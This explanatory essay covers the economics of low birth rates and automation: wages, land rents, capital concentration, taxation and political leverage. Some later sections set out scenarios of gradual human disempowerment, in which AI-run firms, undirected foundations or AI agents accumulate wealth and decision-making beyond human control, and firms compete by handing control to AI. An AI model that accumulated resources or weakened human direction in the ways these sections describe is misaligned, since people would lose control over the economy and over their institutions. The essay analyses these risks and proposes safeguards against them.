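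More robots could still leave workers better or worse off. To study output and pay, Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues (2026), in *Baby Busts and Growth Booms*, compared countries' birth rates in 1950 with their growth from 1970, when the babies of 1950 turned 20, to 2020. They used past births because booming places attract young migrants, which would make a young workforce look like the cause of the boom.

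Across 107 countries, one fewer birth per 100 people was associated with 26% more output per working-age adult by 2020. That is a large difference in births, as the world average fell by only about two per 100 people between 1950 and 2025. Across 722 US commuting zones, one fewer birth per 100 people in 1940 was associated with 16% more wage growth between 1960 and 2020, holding the mix of ages, education, sex and race constant. In both comparisons, incomes did not clearly respond until the smaller generation reached working age.

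The American result holds up better than the cross-country one. When Acemoglu and colleagues adjust for schooling, urbanisation and continent together, the cross-country figure falls from 26% to 4% and could easily be zero. With similar adjustments, the American figure falls to 7% but remains clearly positive. The American result depends on large commuting zones, though, and drops from 16% to 5% if every zone counts equally. The paper also concludes that low birth rates did not reduce countries' total output, but its main long-run estimate is compatible with anything from a quarter less output to nearly 30% more.

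Acemoglu and colleagues attribute the gains to labour-saving technology. Thirty years after a smaller generation starts work, the working-age population is about 15% smaller than it would otherwise have been. With a labour share of 60%, that alone would cut output by about 9%. But productivity, meaning output that the amounts of labour and capital don't explain, is about 16% higher by then, which more than offsets the loss. Countries with fewer births also export more high-tech goods and file a larger share of their patents in computing. The evidence on automation patents is weaker and statistically significant only in the first decade.

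Better education explains little of the American wage gain, and women's employment didn't rise where births were low. Other research the paper cites fits the technology explanation. Farms mechanised when immigration restrictions reduced their supply of workers, and French regions that lost more soldiers in the First World War later produced more labour-saving patents.

Deaths in the Second World War help separate the effects of a smaller population from those of an older one, because soldiers were mostly young men, while civilians died at all ages. Across 31 countries, military deaths equal to 1% of the population were associated with almost 10% higher output per person in 1985. Civilian deaths equal to 1% of the population were associated with about 4% lower output, although that estimate could be due to chance. Acemoglu and colleagues infer that firms respond more to a shortage of young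 workers than to a small population. The evidence is weak, since countries with heavy military losses, such as Germany, may have grown quickly for other reasons.

### How losing workers can raise output

It seems odd that an economy could lose workers and produce as much as before. If more automation was worthwhile, firms could have bought it while they still had the workers. In the model that Acemoglu and colleagues use, the company that designs a new machine captures only part of the benefit, so it develops too little technology to begin with. A labour shortage pushes it to develop more. The effect on output is

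% change in output = s × (1 − a ÷ b) × % change in young workers

Here *s* is young workers' share of income, *a* measures how strongly more automation reduces what an extra young worker is worth to a firm, and *b* measures how quickly the benefits of automation diminish. If young workers earn 30% of all income and their number falls by 10%, output falls by 3% when *a* is zero, stays the same when *a* equals *b*, and rises by 3% when *a* is twice *b*.

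A high *a* is good for output but bad for young workers, because it means machines do the same work as them. In this model, the gains from automation go to the owners of capital and to older, skilled workers. Being scarce still raises young workers' pay directly, so they might gain or lose overall. The American data suggest that workers on average gained.

In most of these countries, fewer births slowed the workforce's growth but did not shrink it. The coming declines are much larger. MIT's *Why falling birth rates haven't slowed economic growth* (2026) reports that China's working-age population is expected to drop from a peak of 1 billion to about 300 million by 2100. With a labour share of 60%, that would cut output by about half if nothing else changed. To offset this over 75 years, productivity would have to grow almost 1 percentage point a year faster, roughly twice the response that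 Acemoglu and colleagues estimate for a drop of one birth per 100 people.

### Fewer people, fewer ideas

The economist Noah Smith objects on his blog, Noahpinion, that people are customers as well as workers. Firms buy robots to sell what the robots make, so a smaller population also gives them less reason to invest. A comparison between countries may miss much of this effect, because a Korean manufacturer short of workers can still sell to Americans. If populations shrink everywhere, it has fewer customers abroad too.

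The same difficulty affects ideas. *The End of Economic Growth?* (Jones, 2022) assumes that people discover ideas and that everyone can use an idea once it exists. Living standards in any one country therefore depend on the total population of the countries that produce ideas. Because low-fertility countries could use ideas from everywhere else, comparing them with other countries doesn't show what would happen if the whole world had fewer people to discover ideas. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore go too far when they consider their results inconsistent with models in which larger populations drive growth.

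In a simple version of Jones's model,

growth rate of knowledge = k × N ÷ A^β

where *N* is the population, *A* is the stock of knowledge, *k* is how good people are at finding ideas, and *β* is how much harder new ideas become to find as knowledge accumulates. If *N* falls at a steady rate, growth dwindles to nothing. The next table applies Jones's formulas to an economy where income per person initially grows by 1% a year. He cites research that puts *β* at about 3.

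| Yearly fall in population | Eventual income per person if ideas don't get harder to find (β = 0) | If they do (β = 3) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 7.4 times today's | 1.9 times |
| 1% | 2.7 times | 1.6 times |
| 2% | 1.6 times | 1.4 times |

In this model, progress stops while the population keeps shrinking, though nobody gets poorer. Jones calls this the Empty Planet result. It comes from continual decline rather than small numbers, because a small but stable population would keep finding ideas and getting richer, though ever more slowly. He also shows that if a society waits too long to raise its birth rate, even the best policy from then on may not restart growth.

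AI that does research would remove this limit. Restrepo extends his production model by letting compute replace scientists as well as other workers. Once machines can do every essential kind of research, the stock of knowledge depends on compute instead of population, and in the long run

growth of output = growth of compute × (1 + 1 ÷ β)

If *β* is 3 and compute grows by 10% a year, output grows by about 13% a year, even if the population is shrinking. Output growth accelerates without limit only if compute growth does too.

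In Jones's model, an extra person makes everyone slightly richer by adding to the stock of ideas. In Restrepo's model, that contribution becomes negligible compared with the discoveries made in data centres, so one economic reason to want more people disappears. This result holds only if machines do every essential step of discovery. If new medicines still have to be tested on human volunteers, for instance, a shrinking population could continue to limit medical progress.

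### When scarcity stops raising wages

How much a shortage helps workers depends on the elasticity of substitution between people and machines. Suppose the workforce shrinks by 20%, the amount of capital stays the same, and labour's share of income starts at 60%. In a standard model with a constant elasticity *σ*,

new wage ÷ old wage = (new output per worker ÷ old output per worker)^(1/σ)

| Elasticity of substitution | Output per worker | Wage | Labour share afterwards |
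|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +9% | +18% | 65% |
| 1 | +9% | +9% | 60% |
| 2 | +10% | +5% | 57% |
| Unlimited | +10% | no change | 55% |

Output per worker rises by almost the same amount in every row, because each remaining worker has more capital. When the elasticity is below 1, wages rise by a larger percentage than output per worker, so capital's share of income falls. When it is above 1, wages still rise, but capital's share rises too. When machines are perfect substitutes for workers, the shortage of workers doesn't raise wages.

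These figures depend on how much households save. If they let the capital stock shrink by 20% as well, wages return to where they started. Suppose instead that households save a constant share of their income, capital wears out at 5% a year, productivity grows by 1% a year and the elasticity is 1. If the population then starts to shrink by 1% a year instead of holding steady, wages are eventually about 13% higher than they would have been, but this gain happens only once. Jones points out that capital per person could keep growing for this reason only if the population shrank faster than capital wore out, which he considers implausible.

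Extra saving may not help workers if it changes which machines people invent. In Acemoglu's (2025) model, wages keep rising in the long run, but a higher saving rate can reduce them at first and slow their later growth by changing the direction of technology.

Scarcity protects workers as long as production needs something only they can do. Restrepo describes the extra pay for a scarce skill as lasting until machines can do every task that requires it. After that, losing half the people with that skill wouldn't raise the wages of the rest.

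A smaller workforce can postpone the point at which wages collapse, but probably not by much. If the workforce halved and the number of machines stayed the same, wages in Korinek and Suh's simulations would collapse once machines could do 90% of tasks instead of 82%. At the average pace of automation in their baseline scenario, that would delay the collapse by about four years, whereas low birth rates take decades to halve a workforce.

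### Which side is an economy on?

Output per worker rises whether a shrinking workforce protects workers or speeds up their replacement, so it can't settle the question. A falling labour share is also ambiguous. Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, prove that for any given amount of capital per worker, one labour share maximises wages. Automation raises wages if it lowers the labour share towards that level, and reduces them if it pushes the share further down. Hopenhayn, Neira and Singhania, in *From Population Growth to Firm Demographics*, argue that slower population growth also lowers the labour share, because fewer new firms form and older firms make up more of the economy.

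A better test is whether wages still rise when workers become scarce for reasons unrelated to demand. Researchers would need to measure wages and output per worker in the same places. If a smaller generation raised output per worker by 10% but wages by only 1%, the implied elasticity of substitution between people and machines would be about 10, and workers would gain very little from being scarce. The test would be more informative if it separated jobs that AI can do entirely from jobs where it only helps. In the first group, pay should follow the price of the AI system regardless of how many people apply.

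The wage gains that Acemoglu and colleagues found suggest that labor scarcity protected American workers more than it sped up their replacement up to 2020, at least on average. But their data end before AI systems could do much office work. American births began their long decline after 2007, so the first of these smaller generations will turn 20 in 2028. Comparing wages in the places where births fell most and least would then show whether scarcity still raises them.

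## Could people be priced out of the economy, and would owning capital protect them?

Restrepo's guarantee that total wages won't fall below their old level may not hold if people compete with machines for land and raw materials. Korinek and Stiglitz (2017) examine where that competition could lead in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*. They start from the shortage of food that limited populations for most of history, which Thomas Malthus described in 1798. People escaped it because production began to grow much faster than the population and parents chose to have fewer children.

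Korinek and Stiglitz think machines could bring back the old shortage of land. Suppose a machine can do anything a worker can. If factories, tools and everything else that workers use multiply as fast as the machines, wages don't have to fall, although labour's share of income goes to zero. But the amount of land doesn't grow. As more workers and machines use the same land, each additional one adds less to output, so real wages fall and landowners collect the gains.

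Machines also multiply more cheaply than people. Raising a child to adulthood takes food, housing and about twenty years, and technology has hardly changed that, while the computing power a dollar buys has doubled roughly every two years. At first people benefit, because machines mostly need materials such as silicon that few people want for themselves. Later, machines and people need the same land and energy, and prices rise beyond what people can earn. The population can fall without anyone starving. Korinek and Stiglitz point out that it's enough for many couples to decide they can't afford the space and education for two children.

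The argument assumes that AI systems, or organisations nobody directs, keep what the machines earn instead of passing it on to human owners.

### Who gets the rent?

Korinek (2018), in *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus*, turns the argument into a model that treats people and machines alike. Both do work, both use up resources, and both increase in number when they get more than they need to maintain themselves. In his simplest example,

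output = T^α × (aN + bM)^(1 − α)

where *T* is land and other fixed resources, *N* and *M* are the numbers of people and machines, *a* and *b* are how much work each does, and *α* is the share of income that goes to landowners. Each person needs an amount *s* to live and raise a replacement. Each machine needs an amount *u* for energy, repairs and its own replacement.

Machines can raise the number of people an economy supports if each machine adds more output than it uses. Once people have filled the land by themselves, this requires

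(1 − α) × b ÷ u > a ÷ s

Below that threshold, a machine uses more than it produces, so each added machine reduces the number of people the economy can support. Above it, machines produce a surplus that can support more people, if people receive it.

The table applies the model to invented numbers. Landowners receive half of all income, and a machine costs as much to maintain as a person, so a machine is worth having only if it does more than twice a person's work. Without machines, the land supports 100 people. Rent on any land that people don't own goes into building and maintaining more machines.

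| Share of land people own | Machine does 1.5 times a person's work | 4 times | 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100 | 133 | 2,525 |
| Half | 53 | 93 | 1,890 |
| A tenth | 11 | 22 | 478 |
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When machines do four times a person's work and people own all the land, a worker earns only a quarter of what it costs to stay alive. The population is still a third larger than before because people live on rent, but with the same machines and no land of their own, nobody survives.

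Even if people are priced out of the economy, it can run on orders for energy, chips and repairs that go into more machines. Korinek calls the common objection that it would collapse for lack of customers a fallacy.

He also states a more general result, that human wages and human numbers fall towards zero as machines improve, unless people keep the whole surplus by denying machines any property, machines have no use for the resources that human goods require, or human work remains essential to something the machines need. Judging by the table, this result seems too strong. With very productive machines, a tenth of the land supports almost five times the original population. Even if rents didn't rise, people who kept a tenth of the land could fence it off and feed a tenth of the original population by their own work, so their numbers can fall to zero only if they lose the land as well.

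People who own capital might lose it without any theft. Korinek (2018), in *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy*, lists greater productivity and greater patience among the legal ways AI systems could accumulate resources. People may also sell their capital. Suppose a family's plot yields $20,000 a year, which just covers its needs, and an AI company that can earn $100,000 a year from the plot offers $2 million for it. At 5% interest, the sale gives the family five times what it needs. But if the family spends all the interest while food and housing prices rise 8% a year, its income no longer covers its needs after 21 years, and by then it can't afford to buy the plot back.

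For this reason, Korinek and Stiglitz suggest forbidding people to sell some of their land and other scarce resources to AI systems, which would create a kind of human "reservation". Energy gets used up, so people would need permanent rights to a supply of it.

### Cheap machines and dear land

A worker's pay can rise when measured in machine-made goods and still fall below what she needs to live. Suppose she earns $50,000 and spends $15,000 of it on essential food, energy and living space. Machines then make everything else so cheaply that her pay buys twice as many phones, films and medicines as before. If the necessities become eight times as expensive relative to those goods, then at the goods' old prices she earns the equivalent of $100,000 but needs $120,000 to live.

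Cheap goods don't automatically make land expensive, though. In *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition*, Song (2026) proves that in a simple economy, the rent on a fixed resource rises only if automation reduces the total resources used to make machine-made goods. Suppose an economy uses 50 of its 100 units of resources to make these goods. If better machines cut that to 10, people have more left to spend on land, and rents rise by 80%. If low prices lead people to buy so much that production takes 60 units, rents fall by 20%. From this starting point, rents can at most double. That limit depends on only people wanting land, as in Song's model. It doesn't apply in the economy that Korinek and Stiglitz describe, where AI systems compete for land too.

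*Capital in the 22nd Century* (Trammell and Patel, 2025) puts the share of the world's income that now goes to owners of natural resources, such as land and minerals, at about 5%. This is much less than in the distant past, and the paper finds few signs of a rise. If land became the main limit on growth, inventors would have more reason to find ways to use less of it, as Korinek and Stiglitz acknowledge. People are therefore unlikely to be outbid for farmland soon, though electricity near a large cluster of data centres could become expensive much earlier.

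Wages could fall below the cost of living even with plenty of land. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) cites Barnett for a 33% chance that this happens within 20 years and a 67% chance within a century. The reasoning is that AI workers could multiply faster than the factories and infrastructure they work with, so each additional worker would add very little. These odds are more a judgement than a calculation, because they depend on how likely one considers the model's assumptions. Barnett also thinks people will probably live very well on a tiny share of income, which is compatible with these odds only if people have some income besides wages.

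### What happened to the horses

Working horses are the usual example of a population that lost its place in the economy. Gregory Clark writes in *A Farewell to Alms* that 3.25 million horses were at work in England in 1901 and fewer than two million in 1924. Employers would have kept them all at a low enough wage, but that wage would not have covered their feed.

The American decline was steeper. Kilby (2007), in *The Demographics of the U.S. Equine Population*, gives these figures for horses and mules:

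| Year | Millions |
|---|---|
| 1900 | 21.5 |
| 1915 | 26.5 |
| 1930 | 18.9 |
| 1940 | 13.9 |
| 1950 | 7.6 |
| 1960 | 3.1 |

The horse population fell by 88% in 45 years, or 4.7% a year, while a fertility rate of 0.8 reduces human births by only about 3.2% a year. The timing is also a reason not to rely on current demand. The number of working horses in England peaked long after steam engines and railways had taken over driving machinery and long-distance haulage, because horses were still needed for ploughing and local delivery. The internal combustion engine then took over that work too.

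But horses, unlike people, couldn't own property, so a horse that couldn't earn its feed had no savings or rent to live on. Horses also couldn't vote for government support. Their owners decided how many foals were born and which animals to keep, whereas people decide for themselves whether to have children. The comparison therefore fits people quite well only if they have neither capital nor political influence.

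Horse numbers also recovered. A survey for the American Horse Council Foundation counted 9.2 million in 2003, most of them kept for recreation. The size of the recovery is uncertain. The Department of Agriculture's 2002 census found only 3.75 million horses, ponies, mules and donkeys, but that census left out most people who keep a horse or two at home. Many of these animals probably live better than cart horses did, but they depend entirely on people continuing to enjoy their company and being able to afford to feed them.

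### Living on capital

Unlike horses, people can own the machines that replace them. Trammell, whose work on human-made goods is discussed above, and Patel, a podcaster, examine what would happen if they did. They start from economist Thomas Piketty's 2013 argument that inequality tends to grow without limit because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past. A worker with two hands has little use for a third hammer, so when the rich accumulated more capital, its returns fell and wages rose. Once robots can replace the workers who use the tools, this check on inequality disappears.

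Income would then depend on what people own, and most people own little. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or are in debt. The richest 1% of households hold 54% of the publicly traded shares that households own, and the poorer half hold 1%. If all income came from shares and nobody's holdings changed, the average person in the poorer half would receive 2% of the average income. Output per person would have to grow fiftyfold before that person's income matched the average American's today.

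Owning a house wouldn't protect people much. Real estate makes up about half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans, and a house near Kansas City, for example, is of no use in making robots. The price of the median American house would buy over 400 acres of pasture in Montana, but few homeowners are likely to make that trade.

*It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, a post on Astral Codex Ten, sets out one version of the argument, which predicts that inequality would freeze. AI would do the work of entrepreneurs as well as employees, and everyone would have equally good AI investment advice, so every fortune would grow at the same rate. *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* objects to such a society even if everyone in it were comfortable, because it would have a permanent ruling caste.

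Trammell and Patel expect the gaps to widen further, because some people will save more than others and the rich can invest in fast-growing companies before the public can. Private firms' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%. Poor countries would also lose their main way of catching up, which has been to combine cheap labour with imported machines.

In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), the economist Brian Albrecht accepts that capital's share of income may rise to 70% or 80%, but thinks labour's share would fall to zero only under very specific conditions. For capital to outgrow labour forever, another machine must always be worth buying, however many there already are. If AI hardware loses 30% of its value each year because better models replace it, and savers require a 3% annual return, a machine must earn about a third of its price every year to be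 worth buying. Fast progress makes machines better substitutes for people, but it also makes them obsolete sooner, which raises the return they must earn.

Inequality could become extreme even without endless accumulation, which Albrecht rightly says needs strong assumptions. Suppose capital's share of income stops at 80%, everyone earns the same wage, and capital income is as concentrated as stock ownership is now. The poorer half's average income would still be only about 22% of the national average. If scarce land stops capital from growing, the extra income may go to landowners instead of workers. In Restrepo's model, workers still earn what it would cost to replace them even if machines are perfect substitutes for their labour, contrary to Albrecht's claim that their labour would become worthless.

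### A shrinking share of a growing fortune

Even universal share ownership might not keep wealth in human hands. *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (Beren, 2024) offers an explanation for the decline of the landed aristocracy, a precedent that Kulveit and colleagues also cite. Founders of new industrial firms could often expand by reinvesting profits instead of raising money from the old families, so the landowners missed most of the growth. Index funds don't solve this problem today, because they hold established companies and miss most start-ups.

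Shareholders also have limited control over the companies they own, since managers know far more about the business. If AI systems founded and ran the fastest-growing firms, human owners might understand even less. Beren reasons that if established owners lose any fraction of their share to newcomers in each round of growth, the losses compound until they have little left. If they lose 1% of their share each round, half is gone after 69 rounds. If they lose half each round, which he thinks is closer to the truth, about 3% is left after five.

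The historical parallel is incomplete, though, because the aristocrats lost their wealth to other people. Humanity as a whole loses its share only if wealth goes to owners who aren't human or to organisations that no human directs. Beren sees little direct commercial reason to build independent AI agents. He expects them to arise through mistakes, malice or a slow increase in autonomy, and thinks rules keeping AI systems under human direction could prevent this. A co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, commenting under Trammell and Patel's essay, considers it more likely that the human share of capital goes to roughly zero.

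AI systems wouldn't need legal rights for this to happen. A company could retain its profits and let AI systems reinvest them, while its shareholders received small dividends and approved whatever the board proposed. Korinek suggests that large technology companies already resemble his machines in that they accumulate wealth and give shareholders little control.

Suppose people direct 90% of all wealth and their part grows by 5% a year, while the other 10% reinvests itself without human direction and grows by 8%. The two are equal when

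90 × e^(0.05t) = 10 × e^(0.08t)

so *t* = ln 9 ÷ 0.03, or about 73 years. If growth compounds once a year instead of continuously, it takes 78. The gap needn't come from worse investments. Both might earn 8%, with people spending 3% of their wealth each year on living. If they spent only 1%, the crossover would take 220 years.

By year 73, people would be 39 times as rich as at the start, but total wealth would have grown 70-fold. If the price of land rose in line with total wealth, people could afford only 56% as much land as at the start, and only about 10% as much after 150 years. Growth in human wealth protects people's access to things machines can make more of, but their access to land and control over companies depend on their share of total wealth.

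### Fewer heirs

Low birth rates change who holds wealth. If couples have *n* children on average and divide their estates equally, each child receives 1/*n* of the parents' wealth. When two such heirs form a couple, they have 2/*n* times what each set of parents had. The next table leaves out growth and spending.

| Children per couple | Wealth per couple, next generation | After four generations |
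|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | ×2.5 | ×39 |
| 1.2 | ×1.67 | ×7.7 |
| 1.5 | ×1.33 | ×3.2 |
| 2 | no change | no change |
| 7 | ×0.29 | ×0.007 |

If every family had 1.2 children, wealth would end up with fewer people, but the gaps between them would stay the same in percentage terms. Inequality grows when family sizes differ. If rich couples have one child and poor couples have three, the ratio between their heirs' fortunes triples every generation. Wages used to reduce this effect, because most children could earn a living whatever they inherited. Trammell and Patel argue that in a fully automated economy, what a generation owns depends almost entirely on the parents' wealth per child and how much of it they pass on.

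This complicates the prediction that high-fertility groups such as the Amish will come to dominate the world. They might make up most of the population but own very little, since with seven heirs per couple, each descendant's share of the family's capital would fall to less than a hundredth of the original in four generations. Trammell and Patel say the prediction would still hold if governments capped inequality. If everyone received an equal payment, each additional child would add a new claim on the economy instead of dividing an existing one.

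Longer lives would also delay inheritance. If parents live to 100, their children may receive the estate at 70, long after deciding how many children they could afford.

When a person without children dies without a will, the law in most countries passes the estate to a surviving spouse, then to relatives such as siblings, nieces and nephews, and to the state if nobody qualifies. People who write a will can leave their estate to friends, a charity or a foundation. Suppose a fifth of couples are childless and the rest have 1.5 children on average, so that the average across all couples is 1.2. If the childless couples leave everything to nieces and nephews, wealth per couple still rises by 67% a generation. If they leave it to foundations, wealth per couple rises by 33%, and the foundations gain a fifth of all family wealth each generation.

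Families would then hold 41% of the original wealth after four generations, or about 120 years, even if foundations grew no faster than family fortunes. Foundations could well grow faster. American foundations generally have to spend at least 5% of their assets a year, but that would barely slow their growth if full automation raised returns far above 5%. If AI systems managed a foundation for a purpose someone wrote down a century ago, humans would barely direct its wealth, and well-meaning childless people could create thousands of such foundations.

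### Taxes, transfers and shares

Korinek and Stiglitz see redistribution as a substitute for insurance that nobody could buy. If people could have signed a contract before knowing whether they would be workers or inventors, they would have insured themselves against AI lowering their wages, and the people who gained from AI would now be paying those who lost.

Land is the easiest thing to tax, because its owners can't move it abroad or produce less of it in response. The revenue would also rise whenever land became more expensive, so sharing it equally would protect people in the situation Malthus feared. If this dividend were 5% of total income, it couldn't do much about inequality, but it could still prevent poverty. In an economy fifty times as large as today's, 5% is two and a half times what the world now produces. The state would have to separate the value of land from that of the buildings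 and irrigation on it, and be strong enough to collect the tax from whoever owned the land.

Capital is a much larger tax base, but it is harder to tax. Albrecht warns that if savers insist on a fixed after-tax return, they will invest less until the pre-tax return rises to compensate, leaving workers with fewer machines. In a standard model where capital earns 40% of income, and ignoring wear and tear, a 50% tax on capital income eventually lowers wages by 37%. Workers end up 16% poorer even if they receive all the revenue. This is a serious objection to heavy capital taxes while most people still live on wages, but a weaker one once they don't, because people with no capital and almost no pay have little to lose from slower growth.

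Trammell and Patel favour a steeply progressive tax on capital, though they accept that it would slow growth more than such a tax does today. They worry more about capital flight. Factories that don't need workers can be built anywhere, perhaps even in orbit. If investors can double their capital in a year, they can shift most of it to a low-tax country within a year by building new factories there. The tax therefore requires governments to cooperate worldwide, including the one that would gain most by refusing. A flat tax on consumption, with the revenue paid back equally to everyone, avoids discouraging saving, but it lets ownership become ever more concentrated.

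The choice of tax base matters too. In *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) expect AI software to become abundant while the compute and robots it runs on remain scarce, so that almost all income eventually goes to the owners of that hardware. They conclude that only policies aimed at this capital can permanently reduce inequality. They also point out that if foreigners own a country's data centres, the effect on domestic inequality is the same as if AI systems owned them. A government can't redistribute income from capital it can't tax, which is a problem for most of the world's population.

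The revenue could pay for a universal basic income. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) reports that Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, suspects this would be only a small part of a solution. It also quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, in favour of taxing capital and using the proceeds to distribute ownership directly. Growiec and colleagues consider either approach workable if what people receive rises with capital income. A payment fixed in today's money could fall short as land and energy became more expensive.

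Giving everyone shares, a policy known as universal basic capital, makes people less dependent on each year's government budget. But some would sell their shares, and once wages are gone, a family that has spent its capital has no way to earn it back. The state would probably have to restrict sales or limit how much people could withdraw, as the reservation proposal does for land. It would also have to look at everything people own before equalising any part of it. In Song's model, dividing land equally increases inequality if the people with the most land had the least money, because their extra land had been compensating for their lack of money.

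A basic income depends on the state continuing to pay people whose work and taxes it no longer needs. Broad ownership of capital requires somewhat less of the state, because a government would have to confiscate the shares or tax them away to stop the dividends. But courts would still have to enforce a small shareholder's claim against a far more capable opponent, and Kulveit and colleagues raise the possibility that people become too weak to defend their property rights at all.

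## Would governments, voters and culture correct the decline?

People whose wages, wealth and numbers were all shrinking would presumably notice, and in a democracy they could vote for candidates who promised to address it. Whether that would work depends on why governments serve their citizens and whether that reason would still hold once machines did most of the work.

### Taxes, soldiers and officials

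Kulveit and colleagues draw on the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued in 1990 that states became more responsive because their rulers relied on the population. A ruler who needs a motivated army has a reason to extend political rights to its soldiers, and one who needs skilled workers has a reason to build schools. In South Korea and Taiwan, autocratic governments invested in education and the rule of law, and both became democracies after about two generations. Even a dictator needs police officers, who might refuse to fire on a crowd.

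AI could make governments less dependent on their citizens. A government might fund itself by taxing AI profits, monitor its citizens with software and defend itself with drones instead of soldiers, who can refuse orders. If AI systems also drafted and interpreted the law, fewer officials would be able to object to it.

The blogger thezvi, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, doubts that citizens' influence over government depends mainly on paying taxes. He recalls Mitt Romney's 2012 campaign remark about the 47% of Americans who paid no income tax. Those people could still vote. In his view, ordinary people's leverage comes mostly from what they could do if pushed too far, such as stop working or rebel. If he is right, automating the army and police would reduce citizens' influence more than a change in who pays taxes would.

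### What oil did to governments

Rentier states are the nearest thing to a test. A ruler with oil money doesn't have to tax citizens, so they have fewer chances to demand something in return, and he can buy the loyalty of the elite and the army. *Oil, Democracy, and Context*, which pools the results of 29 studies, finds that countries with more oil tend to be less democratic, though the strength of the link varies a lot between regions and institutions.

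Political scientists who looked back to 1800 found no strong evidence that oil held back democratisation before the 1970s, but it has done so considerably since then. Until the late 1960s, a few international companies took most of the profits from oil outside the West, and then governments nationalised the industry. This suggests that a resource frees rulers from depending on their citizens only when the rulers control the income. A country whose AI profits all went to foreign companies would have less to tax and wouldn't become a rentier state.

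Norway is the usual counterexample. Ajili and HasaniChenar (2022) contrast it with Saudi Arabia and point out that Norway was a democracy before it found oil and remained one afterwards. Bergougui and Murshed (2020) studied 100 developing countries and found signs that oil harms democracy when they did not account for the institutions each country already had. Some of the damage that people attribute to oil may therefore be due to institutions that were already weak.

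Norway is an encouraging but limited test, because Norwegians went on doing nearly all the work outside the oil industry and paying tax on their wages. The government gained oil income but still needed those taxes. Nobody has yet seen what happens to a long-established democracy that hardly needs its citizens' work.

To estimate how far an ordinary country is from that point, suppose it taxes wages at 40% and capital income at 20%, and has no other taxes.

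| Labour share | Tax revenue, as a share of national income | Part of revenue that comes from wages |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 32% | 75% |
| 50% | 30% | 67% |
| 30% | 26% | 46% |
| 10% | 22% | 18% |

Wages provide most of the revenue until the labour share falls below a third. Well before then, government revenue fails to keep up with the economy. Bastani, Graetz and colleagues (2026) estimated this effect for the European Union in *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure*. In their main scenario, machines take over another 5% of tasks in the private sector and 2.5% in public services. The economy grows by 12%, but the budget deficit rises by nearly 1% of total output, mostly because income shifts from wages to capital, which European governments tax less.

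Automation's effect on the deficit depends on public services. If people want more health care and education as they get richer, and governments provide it, the deficit grows. If governments keep the amount of services fixed, the deficit falls by 1.5% of output, unless foreigners supply the extra capital, in which case it can still rise. So in its early stages, automation would leave European governments still dependent on their citizens, short of money, and with a good reason to look for ways to tax AI.

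### When one institution props up another

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the links between states, markets and culture, which are supposed to keep each of them in check, can do as much harm as good, because a company can fund lobbyists as well as schools. Tobacco firms, for example, spent decades using their profits to influence laws and public attitudes.

They give an example of a remedy that backfires. If AI takes most people's jobs, the government could tax the AI companies and pay everyone an income. That would solve the economic problem, but the state would no longer need its citizens' taxes, and they would depend on it for their income. If they protested, it could threaten to cut that income, and they couldn't withhold taxes in return because they would have no wages. The same difficulty affects culture, because a government would need the power to decide what people may see in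 order to protect them from manipulative AI content. Giving voters more direct control over the government would guard against abuse of that power, but only as long as nobody was manipulating the voters.

Pensioners are a partial counterexample to the idea that depending on the state makes people powerless. Many of them no longer work and live mainly on money from the state, yet politicians in most rich countries are afraid to cut their pensions, because pensioners vote in large numbers and their children expect a pension too. However, a government that abandoned its pensioners would also have to face younger voters whose work it needs. In a fully automated economy, the government wouldn't need the work of younger voters either.

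### Norms that outlive their followers

Kulveit and colleagues treat culture as a kind of evolution in which customs and beliefs compete for followers. Some spread because they help people, others because they exploit human weaknesses. But a custom that did enough damage used to die out with the community that followed it, because that community would lose out to its neighbours. If AI systems can create and pass on culture by themselves, a harmful custom could survive without human followers.

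This kind of self-correction works badly against a preference for small families, even without AI, although people who hold that preference leave fewer descendants. Having one child instead of four often makes parents' lives easier, so the norm may well benefit the people who follow it. When almost every rich country has the same norm, there is no neighbour with a faster-growing population to take over. People learn the norm from films, schools and colleagues as well as from their parents, so it can last as long as children from larger families keep adopting it.

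Suppose women in a large-family community have 3 children on average and everyone else has 1.2. Half the community's children would leave if everyone around them had a small family, and that share falls in proportion as small families become rarer. If the community starts as a tenth of the population, it shrinks at first, but more slowly than everyone else. After ten generations, or about 300 years, it makes up 40% of the population and has begun to grow.

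Now suppose that machines make the films, teach the classes and keep people company, and that they keep presenting small families as normal even when few people still have them. Half the children then leave the community in every generation, so it shrinks by 29% each time (3 × 0.5 ÷ 2.1 = 0.71) and never recovers.

AI systems could just as easily promote large families as small ones. The example shows only that the old safeguard depended on people passing on the norm. Even with the safeguard, correction takes centuries, while automation might take far less time.

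### Two firms that would rather not

Competition might make people give up decisions they would prefer to keep. Suppose two parcel companies each earn $10 million a year, and each owner would give up $3 million a year to keep people making the important decisions. If only one company lets an AI system set prices and choose suppliers, it wins customers and earns $14 million, while its rival's profit drops to $5 million. If both do it, neither has an advantage and both earn $10 million again. The table shows what each outcome is worth to an owner, after subtracting $3 million for lost control if that owner's company uses the AI system.

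| | Rival keeps people in charge | Rival hands over |
|---|---|---|
| Keep people in charge | $10 million | $5 million |
| Hand over to AI | $11 million | $7 million |

Handing over pays each owner more whatever the rival does, so both do it and end up with $7 million each, although they could have had $10 million.

A charge of $1.5 million on handing over to AI could prevent this. An owner whose rival still relies on people would do better to keep them too ($10 million against $9.5 million). But if the rival has already handed over, the owner does better to follow ($5.5 million against $5 million). The charge is therefore too small to reverse the change once both have handed over, and reversing it would take more than $2 million. If the rival is in a country without the charge, an owner who keeps relying on people loses business. Kulveit and colleagues expect countries to face the same problem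 with each other, so they regard limits on AI's influence mostly as stopgaps.

The result depends on how large the advantage is. If the first company to switch gained only $2 million, neither would want to go first. Some owners may also care much less about control than these two do and gladly hand it over.

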